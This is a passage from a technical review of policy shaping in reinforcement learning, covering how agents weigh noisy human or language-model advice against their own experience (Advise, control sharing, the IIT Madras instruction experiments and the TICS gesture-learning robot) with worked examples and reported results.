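| Reduced consistency (L = 1.0, C = 0.55) | Pac-Man | −0.01 | −2.87 | −0.33 | −0.47 |
| | Frogger | 0.02 | −0.32 | 0.05 | 0.00 |
| Reduced frequency (L = 0.1, C = 1.0) | Pac-Man | 0.21 | 0.01 | 0.16 | 0.14 |
| | Frogger | 0.16 | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.03 |
| Moderate (L = 0.5, C = 0.8) | Pac-Man | 0.13 | −0.18 | 0.25 | 0.17 |
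| | Frogger | 0.22 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.05 |

The published table swaps the settings for reduced consistency and reduced frequency, almost certainly by mistake, so −2.87 appears to come from rare but perfect feedback. The paper's text attributes the most extreme failure to reduced consistency, and the captions of the learning curves pair reduced consistency with C = 0.55. One reviewer had pointed out that the submitted table listed the conditions in a different order from the graphs, so the authors probably reordered the columns without moving the settings.

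Advise had the best average in six of the eight comparisons and never did clearly worse than the learner without a teacher. Control sharing came last in all eight and did worse than the learner without a teacher in three, although it had met all of Knox and Stone's criteria on mountain car and cart pole.

### How the rivals were tuned

The reversal is partly due to the settings. In Griffith and colleagues' version of control sharing, each label raises the weight B, which corresponds to β, by 1 for that state and action. At all other time steps, B falls by 0.001. A single label therefore gives the feedback complete control, and after ten labels that control would last another 9,000 steps. When the teacher comments on every action, the agent follows the labels in almost every state it has visited. That works well if the labels are always correct, but at C = 0.55 nearly half of them are wrong.

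The researchers had chosen these settings by hand in the ideal case and kept them for the other three, while Advise received the true value of C each time. So with imperfect feedback, only Advise had any information about how good the teacher was. The researchers acknowledge that other settings might have helped the other methods, and they tested this for action biasing by changing the reward that each label stood for. In Pac-Man, action biasing with a reward of 1,000 did better than the learner without a teacher under moderate feedback but far worse under reduced consistency, where a reward of 0 was best. They left control sharing out of the test because that reward doesn't affect it, but they also didn't vary the rise and fall of B, which do. The −2.87 therefore shows how badly control sharing can fail with the wrong settings, but it is little evidence of how well it could do with better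 ones.

Advise led by a wide margin in the ideal case, which is a fairer test because the researchers had tuned the rival methods for it. This is probably because of how each method handles states where the teacher has so far only said "wrong". In those states, control sharing picks among the remaining actions without regard to experience, while Advise uses the task policy to choose between them.

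The best evidence for a parameter like C comes from a larger version of Frogger, with 33,360 states and moderate feedback. Advise still learned faster than the learner without a teacher, but the three rivals, with unchanged settings, made practically no difference. According to Griffith and colleagues, B would need to start higher and fall more slowly in a game that takes longer to learn. In the small Pac-Man game with unreliable labels, B had stayed too high for too long. C depends only on the teacher, but the right B also depends on the size of the task.

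### When C is wrong

A designer will rarely know C exactly. Griffith and colleagues tested Advise with estimates of 1.0, 0.8 and 0.55 when the true value was 0.8 and the teacher commented on half of the actions. With 0.55, the agent learned hardly faster than without a teacher because it almost ignored the feedback. With 1.0, it learned faster than with the correct value.

The second result makes sense because, if errors are random, the majority of five labels from such a teacher is correct 94 per cent of the time. An agent that trusts the majority completely is therefore usually right and loses no time hesitating. The authors recommend the closest overestimate of C, but they warn that overestimating can produce a poor policy when feedback is rare, since a single mistaken label may go uncorrected for a long time. *CANDERE-COACH* (2024), which studies a different algorithm for learning from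 feedback, similarly notes that correct labels eventually outweigh random errors when feedback is unlimited, but that the errors do serious harm when it is limited.

The advice to overestimate also fails when the teacher is wrong more often than right. In *Reinforcement Learning with Feedback from Multiple Humans with Diverse Skills*, Yamagata, McConville and Santos-Rodríguez (2021) fixed C at 0.8 for simulated trainers of very different quality and found that a wrong value severely damaged learning. If a trainer's true C is 0.2, four out of five labels are wrong, but Advise treats each one as probably right.

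Yamagata and colleagues therefore estimate C while the agent learns. For each action that a trainer has labelled, their method alternates between two steps:

1. It computes P, the probability that the action is optimal, from the task policy, the labels and the current estimate of C.
2. It sets C to the share of labels that were probably correct, which is P times the share of "right" labels plus 1 − P times the share of "wrong" ones.

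The estimate of C starts at 0.5, where labels have no effect, so the first value of P comes from the task policy alone. Suppose a trainer has labelled an action "right" eight times and "wrong" twice. If the task policy gives that action 0.9, the first new estimate of C is 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74, and further rounds bring it close to 0.8. If the task policy gives the action only 0.1, the first new estimate is 0.26, and further rounds move it toward 0.2. The same ten labels can therefore lead the agent to estimate that the trainer is mostly right or mostly wrong, depending on its task policy.

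An agent with a poor policy could therefore misjudge a good trainer, a problem Sridharan's weight also has early in learning. To reduce this risk, Yamagata and colleagues average the estimates over the states the agent visits, giving more weight to states with many labels and large Q-values. They tested the method in Pac-Man with eight simulated trainers whose true consistency ranged from 0.2 to 0.9, and all eight estimates converged on the correct values. The trainer with C = 0.2 was about as useful as one with C = 0.8, because the agent can reverse the labels once it estimates that a trainer is usually wrong.

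*Active Query Selection for Crowd-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Erskine, Yamagata and Santos-Rodríguez, 2025) replaces the single estimate for each trainer with a probability distribution over possible values of C. The paper compares this method with a fixed value of 0.8 for trainers whose true consistency was 0.8, 0.6, 0.4 or 0.2. Estimation did well throughout, while the fixed value did poorly whenever it was wrong. The fixed value gave the best result overall when it was correct, so learning C works less well than already knowing it.

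In their full method, the agent also chooses which actions to ask about, requesting labels after an episode for the decisions it is least certain of. On a simulator of type 1 diabetes, with four simulated trainers, it kept a virtual adult's blood glucose in the target range 88.6 per cent of the time during training. The figure was 80.4 per cent with labels on randomly chosen decisions and 60.6 per cent with none. On Taxi, a grid game with many good routes, choosing questions this way made almost no difference.

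### Errors that repeat

All these experiments used simulated teachers whose mistakes were independent of one another, as the formula assumes. Griffith and colleagues suppose that the person knows the right answer and that noise in the channel sometimes corrupts it, as when a speech recogniser mishears a word. On this assumption, they argue that the feedback will eventually be enough to identify the optimal action, as long as C isn't 0.5 and labels keep coming.

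This error model doesn't cover a teacher who is mistaken about the task. The teacher who mixes up left and right, for example, approves each time the robot turns back in cell 4. After three such labels, with C = 0.8, Advise gives the wrong action a probability of 0.98. The trained robot's softmax policy gave the correct action a probability of 0.55, and multiplying the two policies reduces this to 0.02. To outweigh the three labels, the task policy would have to give the correct action odds of more than 64 to 1. After ten labels, the odds would have to be more than a million to one.

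Measuring C accurately wouldn't prevent this. Suppose a teacher judges four out of five actions correctly and always gives the same verdict on the same action. Counting correct labels would give C = 0.8. Since later labels on an action only repeat the first, the probability that the verdict is correct stays at 0.8, but the formula gives 0.94 after two labels and 0.98 after three. If errors were random, the teacher would approve a wrong action three times in a row in fewer than one case in a hundred, but this teacher does so in one case in five.

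Such patterns are common in practice. *Improving interactive reinforcement learning* (2019) compared trained agents as advisers to a learner and found that specialised advisers did well themselves but knew little about states outside their usual routes. Their errors would be concentrated in those states. One of the NeurIPS reviewers gave the example of teaching a rat to pull a chain. The trainer first rewards the rat for approaching the chain, then only for touching it, and finally only for pulling it, so the same action deserves approval early on and none later. The authors replied that early labels would guide exploration and that the agent's own policy would take over once the labels stopped. However, labels in Advise don't expire, so approval from the first stage keeps its full weight unless the trainer later cancels it with "wrong" labels. Otherwise, the task policy has to become confident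 enough to overrule it.

Estimating C doesn't solve the problem either, because both methods above give each trainer one value for all states. A trainer who is always right in nine regions and always wrong in the tenth would get a C of about 0.9 everywhere. Yamagata and colleagues suggest estimating C separately for groups of states, which could reveal a trainer who is unreliable only in some situations. The agent would still need enough experience of its own in the tenth region to notice that the trainer's feedback conflicts with it.

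### Human teachers and the meaning of silence

Cederborg, Grover and colleagues tested Advise with 26 volunteers in *Policy Shaping With Human Teachers* (2015). The volunteers watched recorded games of Pac-Man and pressed one key for a correct action and another for a bad one. The character paused after each move to give them time to respond. The researchers used these labels to train Q-learning agents for 1,000 games. They set C to 0.7 without measuring it. For comparison, they used a simulated teacher that labelled the same moves according to one policy that always won.

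On the first test board, agents averaged 426 points without a teacher, 444 with the simulated one and 462 with people. On the second, they averaged 354, 372 and 413. The researchers had expected the simulated teacher to do best. It did worse than people because it called an action wrong whenever its own policy would have chosen another, even if the action was also a good way to win. In effect, it made systematic errors, while people recognised several winning strategies.

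The version of the formula probably mattered here too. Cederborg and colleagues used the version that allows several optimal actions, in which an unlabelled action keeps a probability of 0.5. Approval can then at most double an action's weight relative to an unlabelled one, while repeated disapproval can bring it close to zero. This version suits teachers who approve of several good actions, and it makes a mistaken "right" less harmful than a mistaken "wrong".

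The study shows that labels from ordinary people can speed up learning with this method. It is weaker evidence for the assumptions behind the formula, though the authors say it shows that those assumptions are reasonable. The volunteers judged slow recordings, so delayed feedback was hardly a problem, and the authors note that a person who misjudges an action once may be more likely to misjudge it again. The study also did not compare the method with control sharing.

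The volunteers gave no label about 30 per cent of the time. Advise ignores these silences, but they might contain information. To test this, the researchers asked the volunteers to judge the same games again, mirrored so that they looked new. They told half the volunteers that Pac-Man would take silence to mean it had made no mistake, and the other half that it would take silence to mean it could have done better. The first instruction made the labels less useful, lowering the averages to 447 and 371. The second left them almost unchanged, at 459 and 410.

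The researchers also changed how the agent interpreted silence. Treating it as "right" improved learning, even with labels from people who had been told that it meant the opposite. This doesn't establish that people generally stay silent when they are satisfied. The recorded play was better than random, so labelling every action in the recordings as good also worked better than labelling every action as bad. With a recording of bad play, counting silence as approval could well do harm.

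### Language models as teachers

Recent work on policy shaping often replaces the person with a language model, which can comment on every step. Shoaeinaeini and Harrison (2024), in *Guiding Reinforcement Learning Using Uncertainty-Aware Large Language Models*, used BERT, an early, small language model, to recommend actions in a grid world where the agent must pick up a key, open a door and reach a goal. They first trained BERT on correct actions until it chose the right one 90 per cent of the time.

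At each step, they run BERT several times with different parts of its network switched off at random, a technique called Monte Carlo dropout, and average the action probabilities. They then compute the entropy H of the average, which is 0 when BERT is certain and 1 when it has no preference. The agent acts on

(1 − H) × BERT's probabilities + H × the task policy's probabilities

This mixture amounts to control sharing in which BERT decides with probability 1 − H, although the paper calls it policy shaping. The weight 1 − H measures confidence in the advice model and includes no term like C. The paper notes that low uncertainty doesn't guarantee a correct answer.

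The task policy's confidence doesn't affect the weight either. Suppose there are two actions and BERT gives the wrong one a probability of 0.95, so that H is about 0.29. Even if the task policy has learned to give the correct action 0.999, the agent takes it only 32 per cent of the time. Multiplying the two policies, as Advise does, would raise that to 98 per cent.

The language model helped a lot, but the uncertainty estimate added little. The total reward over training, measured as the area under the learning curve, was 938 without advice, 4,240 with BERT run once per step and 4,319 with dropout. A fixed schedule that gradually withdrew the advice reached 2,978. When BERT was wrong, its entropy exceeded 0.5 in 80 per cent of cases with dropout and in 76 per cent without. BERT therefore kept most of the control in the remaining fifth of its errors.

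Bhatta, Dangol and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware LLM-Guided Policy Shaping for Sparse-Reward Reinforcement Learning*, kept the same formula but trained BERT on the solutions of a planning program. BERT then matched the planner's choice 99.17 per cent of the time. On an eight-by-eight grid, their agent succeeded in 99.7 per cent of training episodes. It succeeded in 72.3 per cent when it used BERT without dropout, and in none without advice. Dropout helped much more here than in Shoaeinaeini and Harrison's study, but both studies used a single random seed, so chance may explain part of the difference. Since the adviser was almost always right, the experiment also gives little evidence of how the agent would cope with bad advice.

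Other designs limit the harm from a mistaken model without estimating its reliability. *Teaching RL Agents to Act Better* (2025) uses suggestions from a model that processes images and text, but lets them shape the policy only early in training. *Policy-Invariant Reward Shaping from LLM Feedback* (2026) changes the reward instead. A language model scores each state, and the agent receives the discounted score of the new state minus the score of the old one. The agent gives back on leaving a state what it gained by entering it, so a robot can't keep collecting reward by moving back and forth between two cells. The best policies stay the same however wrong the scores are, although bad scores can still slow learning.

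*Certified Predictive Value-of-Advice Gating* (2026) argues that uncertainty alone is a poor guide to when an agent needs advice. Every plausible estimate of the values may favour the same action in an unfamiliar state, so that advice would change nothing, while a small change in the estimates may reverse the choice in a familiar one. The method therefore queries the language model only if a cautious estimate of the benefit justifies the cost, and separately uses confidence bounds on the recommended action to decide whether to carry it out.

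## Choosing between instructions and experience: the IIT Madras experiments

Advise needs a figure for the teacher's accuracy, which the designer has to supply or the agent has to estimate. A group at the Indian Institute of Technology (IIT) Madras built an agent that did not need this figure and instead compared its certainty about its task policy with its certainty about its advice model. In his master's thesis, *Beyond Rewards*, Pradyot (2012) tried two ways of measuring those certainties. The work also appeared in two papers, *Instructing a Reinforcement Learner* (2012), written with Manimaran and Ravindran, and *Integrating Human Instructions and Reinforcement Learners* (2012), with Natarajan as a fourth author.

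### Obeyed instructions and doubtful generalisations

The thesis defines an instruction as advice that the agent must follow, even when its own policy would select a different action. The agent stores each instruction with the state in which it arrived, and the advice model is trained on these pairs. The agent uses the confidence criterion only when the teacher is silent, to choose between its task policy and the advice model's prediction of what the teacher would say.

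In the corridor, a robot told "right" in cell 3 goes right. If it later reaches cell 2 and receives no instruction, the advice model may output "right" there too, because the cells are neighbours, but the robot can reject that advice. Pradyot's own example is a cooking robot about to touch a hot bowl. The teacher tells it to keep away, and the robot obeys and learns to keep away from hot things. Another robot might wrongly learn from the same correct instruction to keep away from bowls. In this design, the robot can doubt the generalisation but not the instruction.

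Most robots that receive advice can still choose a different action. A robot that always obeys gives the teacher a reliable way to prevent a dangerous action, but it also carries out a mistaken instruction at once, however much it has already learned.

Pradyot distinguishes two kinds of instruction. His π-instructions are contextual instructions, such as "jump" when a robot meets a puddle. A feature instruction, or Φ-instruction, names the parts of the state that matter. "Ignore the ball's colour" is a feature instruction for a robot learning to throw. If a state is (green, heavy, cube, wet) and only colour and shape matter, the agent shortens it to (green, cube). In the thesis's notation, the policy is

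π(s, a) = G(Φ(s), a)

where Φ reduces the state to the relevant features and G gives the probability of an action in the reduced state. A contextual instruction sets the probability of one action to 1. A feature instruction sets Φ and leaves the agent to find the best action itself, which is easier when there are fewer states to learn about.

In one of the test games, the agent has to take a diamond out of a room with eight moving opponents. One of them chases the agent and holds it up, another takes the diamond back, and the other six are only moving obstacles. The roles change every episode, and a feature instruction identifies the two opponents that matter. In a room of 100 squares, ignoring the other six reduces the number of possible combinations of positions from 100⁹ to a million. The agent received instructions in half of its 120,000 episodes. In tests without instructions, it had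 to work out the roles from the opponents' movements, but it still finished faster than an earlier method that had trained for 60,000 episodes on a simplified version of the game. The agent used no confidence criterion here, although Pradyot notes that one could help when instructions are too scarce to train a good model.

### Two thresholds on the Transporter task

The experiment on contextual instructions used a simulated robot that moves an object along a 15-foot path with a slope in the middle third. The object is a sphere, a cube or a cylinder and weighs up to 15 pounds. The robot can carry it with one arm or two, or push it, and each action moves it up to five feet. Carrying with one arm is the fastest, but the robot may drop the object, especially if the object is heavy or the robot is on the slope. The best action therefore depends on shape, weight and position.

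Each choice is an option, a course of action that lasts for several time steps. The Q-learner values options in much the same way as single actions, but discounts later value by the time τ that the option took:

Q(s, o) ← (1 − α) Q(s, o) + α [ R + γ^τ max Q(s′, o′) ]

R is the discounted reward collected while the option runs. The reward is −1 until the object arrives, so faster deliveries score better.

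At each decision, the researchers had a fixed probability of telling the agent the best option, and they stopped instructing it after a set number of episodes. The agent's advice model was a k-nearest-neighbour classifier with k = 3, which finds the three most similar states that have stored instructions and uses those instructions to predict an option. When the agent received no instruction, it chose an option in three steps.

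1. It computed its confidence in the advice model as 1/d², where d is the distance from the current state to the nearest stored state with the predicted option.
2. It computed the Q-learner's confidence from the variance of the Q-value of its best option. The more the estimate still fluctuated, the lower the confidence.
3. It followed the advice model if the first confidence was above 50 and the second was below 0.5. Otherwise it followed the Q-learner.

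The Q-learner therefore decides when both it and the advice model are confident, and also when neither is. Pradyot calls this giving the Q-learner the benefit of the doubt, since the advice model might have generalised badly or the instructor might have been wrong, while the Q-learner should improve with experience. The rule never compares the two confidences, so they don't have to be on the same scale, but the designer has to tune each threshold to the task.

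That tuning depends on units. A confidence above 50 means a distance below about 0.14. Suppose the robot has stored an instruction for a 10-pound sphere and now has to move a 9-pound one. If the designer measures weight in pounds, the distance and the confidence are both 1, so the robot doesn't reuse the instruction. Dividing the weights by 15, so that they run from 0 to 1, raises the confidence to 225, and the robot does reuse it. The other threshold depends on the rewards. If confidence is simply 1 divided by the variance, changing the reward from −1 to −10 multiplies every variance by 100, and the threshold would have to fall from 0.5 to 0.005 to have the same effect.

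With this rule, the agent converged after around 2,000 episodes. Ordinary Q-learning took more than 10,000 to reach similar performance, even though it obeyed the same instructions when given. The two agents differed only in whether they reused past instructions in new states, so the ordinary Q-learner had to try every option again for a 9-pound sphere after learning what to do with a 10-pound one. More frequent instructions made learning even faster.

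Following the nearest-neighbour classifier alone gave worse results than combining it with the Q-learner, so the Q-learner did contribute. The experiment shows that the rule can cope with imperfect generalisation. It did not test a faulty instructor, the other reason for favouring the Q-learner in doubtful cases, because the instructions always named the best option.

A mistaken advice model might keep control for a long time. The Q-learner becomes confident when the value of its best option settles, and that value changes only when the agent tries the option. While the advice model chooses another option, the agent tries the Q-learner's choice only by exploring. With three options and the thesis's ε of 0.07, random exploration would pick it about once in 43 decisions. Even a settled value doesn't prove that the option is best, because the agent may have tried the alternatives too rarely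 to value them correctly.

Later systems with neural networks use similar tests. In *Action Advising with Advice Imitation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), a network learns to imitate past advice, and the agent reuses that network's predictions only in states similar to those where it received advice. This improved learning speed and final performance in three Atari games. In *Methodical Advice Collection and Reuse in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Sahir, Das and colleagues added a measure of the agent's uncertainty about its value estimates. They trained a second network on the same data as the agent and used Monte Carlo dropout to measure the variance of the second network's Q-values, averaged over all actions.

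The agent in their study asks the teacher for advice when this uncertainty is high. Once it has asked all the questions it is allowed, it reuses imitated advice when the imitation network's uncertainty is low enough. Both thresholds adjust to the uncertainties seen so far, so the designer doesn't have to tune them for each game. On five Atari games, using both uncertainties did no better than an earlier method that used only the imitation network's.

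### One gesture, two meanings

A teacher who points at something may be giving either kind of instruction. In the thesis's example, someone is looking for the key to a cupboard, and a friend points at a heavy paperweight. The friend may mean that the key is near the paperweight, or that the paperweight would break the lock. Someone who points at an object while teaching a robot could mean "go to that object" or "only that object matters now".

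Pradyot studied this problem with the Sorter task, in which a robot must put three objects into baskets of the same colour. There are three baskets, and every object matches at least one. A correct drop earns 50 points, a wrong drop loses 50, and every other action loses 1. Each object takes four actions (go to it, pick it up, go to a basket, drop it), for a total of 12. According to the thesis, 11 steps are enough, presumably because a robot that starts beside an object can skip the first action.

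In the first six episodes, a person instructed every action. The robot obeyed each gesture as a contextual instruction, but stored it under both interpretations. After that the instructions stopped, and three models competed for control:

- an advice model that predicted which action the teacher would name
- an advice model that predicted which object the teacher would single out, combined with a Q-learner that saw only the relevant features
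- an ordinary Q-learner that saw the whole state

Both advice models were Markov logic networks, which are lists of weighted logical formulas. Each true instance of a formula multiplies the probability of a situation, before rescaling, by e raised to the power of the formula's weight. Two of the formulas printed in the thesis concern going to a basket. One counts against going anywhere, with a weight of −8.25, and the other favours going to a basket that matches the object in the robot's arm, with a weight of 15.59. If nothing else mattered, the odds of going to a matching basket would be e^7.34, or about 1,500 to 1, and the odds of going to any other basket would be about 1 to 3,800. The teacher had never stated the rule about colours, so this is an impressive generalisation from six episodes, but it also shows how quickly an advice model can become almost certain.

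At each step, the robot measured each model's confidence by its margin, the gap in probability between the model's two most likely actions. The robot followed the model with the largest margin, and the ordinary Q-learner updated its values whichever model the robot followed. This rule has no thresholds to tune, but the three margins have to be comparable. Najar and Chetouani call the margin a confidence criterion, and Najar and colleagues later used it on a robot that had to learn what its instructions meant.

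In one experiment, Pradyot replaced one of the colours with a new one every 200 episodes. Each time, an ordinary Q-learner's performance fell sharply because it had to learn a new set of states from scratch. The combined system handled the changes well, since "the same colour" applies to any colour. The comparison favours it somewhat, because the ordinary Q-learner had no way to represent sameness of colour. The combined system also kept improving after the instructions had ended. Pradyot's explanation is that control gradually shifted from the advice models to the system's Q-learner, whose margins grew with experience. The advice models had low confidence in some states that the six episodes hadn't covered well, and the Q-learner filled these gaps.

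A second experiment, with random starting colours, compared the two interpretations. A system that treated every gesture as a feature instruction stopped improving at around 40 steps per episode. One that treated every gesture as a contextual instruction did much better. The full system, which chose between the interpretations in each state, did about as well as the contextual one and needed 13 steps per episode after 1,000 episodes.

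Pradyot suspected that the two extra steps came from states where the system had preferred the weaker interpretation. The model based on feature instructions still chose nearly 20 per cent of the actions, and its share was slowly rising. This result doesn't support the thesis's claim elsewhere that the method prunes out the worse interpretation. Pradyot calls the margin a "naive" measure that fails to capture the confidence of the advice models. He thinks it did little damage here because the task was small enough for the better model to compensate.

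There is even less evidence on mistaken teaching. *Integrating Human Instructions and Reinforcement Learners* lists the agent's ability to unlearn what a teacher has taught among its contributions, based on a few simple tests with faulty instruction models, but it doesn't present the results. According to the thesis, the agent seemed to overcome the faulty models quite well in initial experiments when it used better confidence measures than the margin.

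The group also tried the system on a real robot with an arm and a depth camera. A second camera tracked the teacher's right arm, and the software extended a line from the shoulder through the wrist to find the object. At three metres, a five-degree error in that line shifts the target by about 26 centimetres, which could be enough to pick out a neighbouring object. The robot would then obey an instruction the teacher never gave, and both advice models would learn from it. The researchers made the task easier by placing the objects and baskets carefully and by colouring the boxes under the objects, because the camera couldn't reliably detect the small objects. The thesis gives no performance figures for the robot, so it is best to read this part as a demonstration.

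### What changes a margin

A margin can be small because a model has too little information to identify the best action, or because two actions are both good. If the robot is holding a red object and two of the baskets are red, the formulas above make the advice model for actions give each red basket a probability near 1 of being right. Rescaling reduces each probability to about one half, so the margin is 0. Control then passes to any other model that favours one action, even if there is little evidence for it. Pradyot recognises this problem and asks whether such a measure is the right way to choose between interpretations.

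Pradyot suggested voting as an alternative, with the robot adding the models' probabilities for each option. Suppose the action model gives 0.5 to each of the red baskets, A and B, while the feature model gives 0.6 to the blue basket, C, and 0.4 to A. The margins are 0 and 0.2, so the robot follows the feature model and goes to C, the wrong basket. With voting, A gets 0.9, C 0.6 and B 0.5, so the robot correctly goes to A. Pradyot didn't expect voting to make a difference in the Sorter task, because each of his models covered the whole task. He thought it better suited to models that cover different parts of a problem. He also proposed that the measure take account of the rewards earned after following each model, so that a misleading model would lose influence.

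Margins are also hard to compare across different kinds of model, because the advice models produce probabilities but a Q-learner produces values, which the designer has to choose how to convert. The thesis mentions only ε-greedy selection for the Q-learner. Taken literally, that would give the best action a probability of 1 − ε plus a small share of ε, and the margin would be 1 − ε in every state without a tie, however much the agent had learned. Since Pradyot reports that the Q-learner's confidence grew, he must have used some other conversion.

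Softmax is the obvious candidate. Its usual form, which the textbook chapter *Learning to Act* gives, first divides each Q-value by a temperature τ (unrelated to the duration of an option). A high temperature makes the actions almost equally likely, and a low one makes the best action almost certain. Take three actions with Q-values of 1.0, 0.9 and 0, and an advice model with a margin of 0.30:

| Temperature | Probabilities of the three actions | Q-learner's margin | Who decides |
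|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.44, 0.40, 0.16 | 0.04 | Advice model |
| 0.1 | 0.73, 0.27, 0.00 | 0.46 | Q-learner |

The rows differ only in temperature. Multiplying all the rewards by ten at a temperature of 1 would have the same effect, as with the larger reward in the corridor.

With rewards as large as those in the Sorter task, a single experience can push the margin close to its maximum. If all eight actions start with a Q-value of zero, the learning rate is 0.1 and the temperature is 1, one successful drop raises the value of "drop" in that state to 5 and the margin from 0 to 0.95. One failed drop lowers the value to −5 but leaves the other seven actions tied, so the margin stays at 0. In both cases the agent has tried only one action once, which the margin doesn't reflect. The variance used in the Transporter task is at least meant to measure how settled an estimate is. It can also show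 that a Q-learner has firmly established two nearly equal values, whereas aLow margin would look the same as indecision.

A designer can fit the temperature to data. *LoMASA* (2026), a sales assistant that helps companies prepare quotes, uses a language model to answer multiple-choice questions about each quote. For each type of question, the developers choose the temperature that makes the correct answers in a validation set most probable. If the model's confidence in either of its answers falls below a threshold, a slower stage reasons about the case before answering.

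In the three-action example, suppose the first action was best in 73 of 100 such cases and the second in the other 27. The fitted temperature would be about 0.1, and the margin of 0.46 would be the difference between how often each of the two actions was best. But a robot that is still learning its task has no such cases except the teacher's instructions, and using those would assume the teacher is right. The fit would also go out of date as the Q-values changed.

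*Seek Before You Move* (2026), a study of agents that navigate by following written directions, still uses the margin to measure confidence, and compares successful runs with failed ones. If confidence is similar in both, the model doesn't reliably detect when it has lost track of its progress. The study scores each action by the average log-probability of its tokens, the pieces of text that a language model produces, so that longer descriptions aren't at a disadvantage. Averaging also changes the scale of the margin. For two actions of three tokens each, whose total log-probabilities differ by 3, the margin is 0.91 using totals and 0.46 using averages. This matters little when comparing successes and failures scored in the same way, but it would matter if the margin were compared with another model's.

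Choosing the most confident adviser can be worse than choosing at random. In *Auditability Is Not One Property*, Liu (2026) extracted rules from eight separately trained agents. Each rule linked a type of situation to an action with a certain confidence, and a combined policy followed the most confident rule that applied. On Acrobot, where the agent swings up a two-part pendulum and the worst score is −500, the rules disagreed in 89 per cent of decisions. The combined policy scored −443, while picking one of the applicable rules at random scored −187.

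Liu traced most of this failure to a mismatch between the rules and the tests. The rules recorded actions that the agents had sampled at random from their policies during training, but the tests used policies that always took the most probable action. When Liu rebuilt the rules from the agents' most probable actions, following the most confident one scored −142, and picking at random scored −234. The rules covered about as many situations as before and disagreed almost as often, so the improvement came from confidences that described the behaviour in use. On cart pole, where higher scores are better, the same change lowered the result slightly, from 206 to 191.

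## Instructions whose meaning must be learned: the TICS robot

Pradyot's agents knew in advance which action or object each instruction named. In *Interactively Shaping Robot Behaviour with Unlabeled Human Instructions* (Najar, Sigaud and Chetouani, 2020), the robot recognises a gesture as an instruction but doesn't know which action it stands for. Programming the meanings in advance would take engineering skill for each new task and make every teacher use the same signals. The robot therefore learns what the gestures mean while it learns the task, and uses those meanings to learn faster.

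Suppose the teacher raises a fist in cells 1, 2 and 3 of the corridor. If the robot learns that "right" is best in cell 1, it can guess that a fist means "right" and go right in the other two cells without trying "left" first. The gesture groups states that need the same action. Without gestures, a robot with 864 states and nine actions must learn 7,776 preferences. With nine gestures, it stores one gesture for each state and learns nine preferences for each gesture, 945 items in all. This reduction disappears if the teacher uses almost as many gestures as there are states.

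Gestures alone may not be enough to work out what the teacher wants. *Interactive Learning from Unlabeled Instructions*, by Grizou, Iturrate and colleagues, describes an agent moving through a T-shaped world whose goal is at one end of the top bar. The teacher marks each move as correct or incorrect, using signals the agent doesn't yet understand. If the agent only moves left and right along the bar, it can't tell whether the goal is on the left and the first signal means "correct", or the goal is on the right and that signal means "incorrect". It can find out by also moving up and down the stem, where both goals require the same moves. The robot of Najar and colleagues doesn't face this ambiguity, because it also receives an evaluation it already understands, which can be a reward, the teacher's approval and disapproval, or both.

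### The four parts

The system's name, TICS, stands for Task, Instruction, Contingency and Shaping, after its four parts.

The task model uses an actor-critic method to learn which action is best in each state. It stores a preference p(s, a) for each state and action, and softmax turns these preferences into action probabilities. After each step, the critic computes how much better or worse the outcome was than its estimate, δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s), where V is the estimated value of a state. The actor then adds βδ to the preference for the action just taken, where β is a learning rate set to 0.1. Approval adds β to the same preference and disapproval subtracts it, but neither changes the critic's values.

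The contingency model counts how often the robot has seen each gesture in each state and treats the most frequent one as the true instruction. If the robot has seen a fist twice in a cell and an open hand once, it assumes the teacher meant the fist. The teacher therefore doesn't have to repeat an instruction on every visit, and the robot can disregard an occasional misreading.

The instruction model learns what each gesture means. It has a preference p(i, a) for each action under each gesture i. Whenever the task model changes a preference in some state, the instruction model makes the same change for the gesture stored there:

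Δp(i, a) = Δp(s, a)

The shaping component selects which policy to follow by comparing the task policy's margin in the current state with the stored gesture's margin, using the measure from Pradyot's Sorter task. The robot follows the instruction model if the gesture's margin is larger, and the task model otherwise. Pradyot's agents had to obey a direct instruction, but a TICS robot can disregard even one that the teacher has just given.

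### How a gesture gains control

Suppose the robot is in a maze with four actions, learns only from approval and disapproval, and starts with every preference at zero. In cell A the teacher raises a fist, meaning "north". Both margins are zero, so the task model decides, but its preferences are all equal. Over several visits the robot tries east, south and west and receives disapproval each time, then goes north and receives approval. For both cell A and the fist, the preferences are now 0.1 for north and −0.1 for each other action. Softmax turns these into probabilities of 0.289 for north and 0.237 for each other action, a margin of 0.05.

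The robot then reaches cell B for the first time, and the teacher raises a fist again. The task model's margin there is zero, so the fist's margin of 0.05 is enough to give the instruction model control, and the robot goes north at once. The teacher's approval raises the fist's preference for north to 0.2 and its margin to 0.08, while cell B's margin is only 0.03. After ten approvals in various cells the fist's margin is 0.33, and after thirty it is 0.84.

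The fist's preferences are the sum of what the robot has learned in the cells where it stored a fist, so if north is best in all of them, the fist's margin is at least as large as any single cell's. The task model determines the action only when there is a tie, when the robot has no gesture for a state, or when its experience in one cell strongly contradicts the gesture.

### Simulations with a perfect teacher

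Najar and colleagues tested TICS on two simulated tasks, with 1,000 training sessions in each condition. In object sorting, a robot with two hands and eight actions has to pick up an object and put it on one side if it is plain and on the other if it is patterned. A session has converged when the robot does this in exactly four steps. In the maze, the robot starts in a random place, and a session has converged when the robot reaches the goal in fewer than 24 steps. They report the 99th percentile, the number of steps within which 99 per cent of sessions converged. This is close to a worst case, so a method that is fast on average can still do badly on it.

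When the simulated teacher judged every action and gave an instruction wherever the robot needed one, sorting took 103 steps and the maze took 39. With feedback alone, sorting took 503 steps and the maze 393. When a reward replaced the feedback, instructions reduced the number of steps for the maze from about 25,000 to 3,011. Sorting took 1,298 steps with instructions. Without them, 716 of the 1,000 sessions never found the four-step solution, although the robot did find a five-step one.

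A robot that converges after 39 steps has learned to read the gestures but not yet the maze, and it still depends on the teacher in cells where it has no stored gesture. Over a whole maze session, the teacher gave at most 46 judgements and 181 instructions, or 227 signals in total, compared with 568 judgements without instructions. In sorting, the totals were 159 with instructions and 563 without. Instructions therefore reduced the teacher's effort, but by less than they reduced the number of steps.

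### When the robot receives the wrong instruction

In the next experiment, the robot sometimes perceived a random wrong gesture instead of the right one. The table shows the 99th percentile of steps to convergence.

| Wrong instructions | Sorting, feedback | Maze, feedback | Sorting, reward | Maze, reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 103 | 39 | 1,298 | 3,011 |
| 10% | 329 | 49 | 1,316 | 5,325 |
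| 30% | 568 | 253 | 1,543 | 11,566 |
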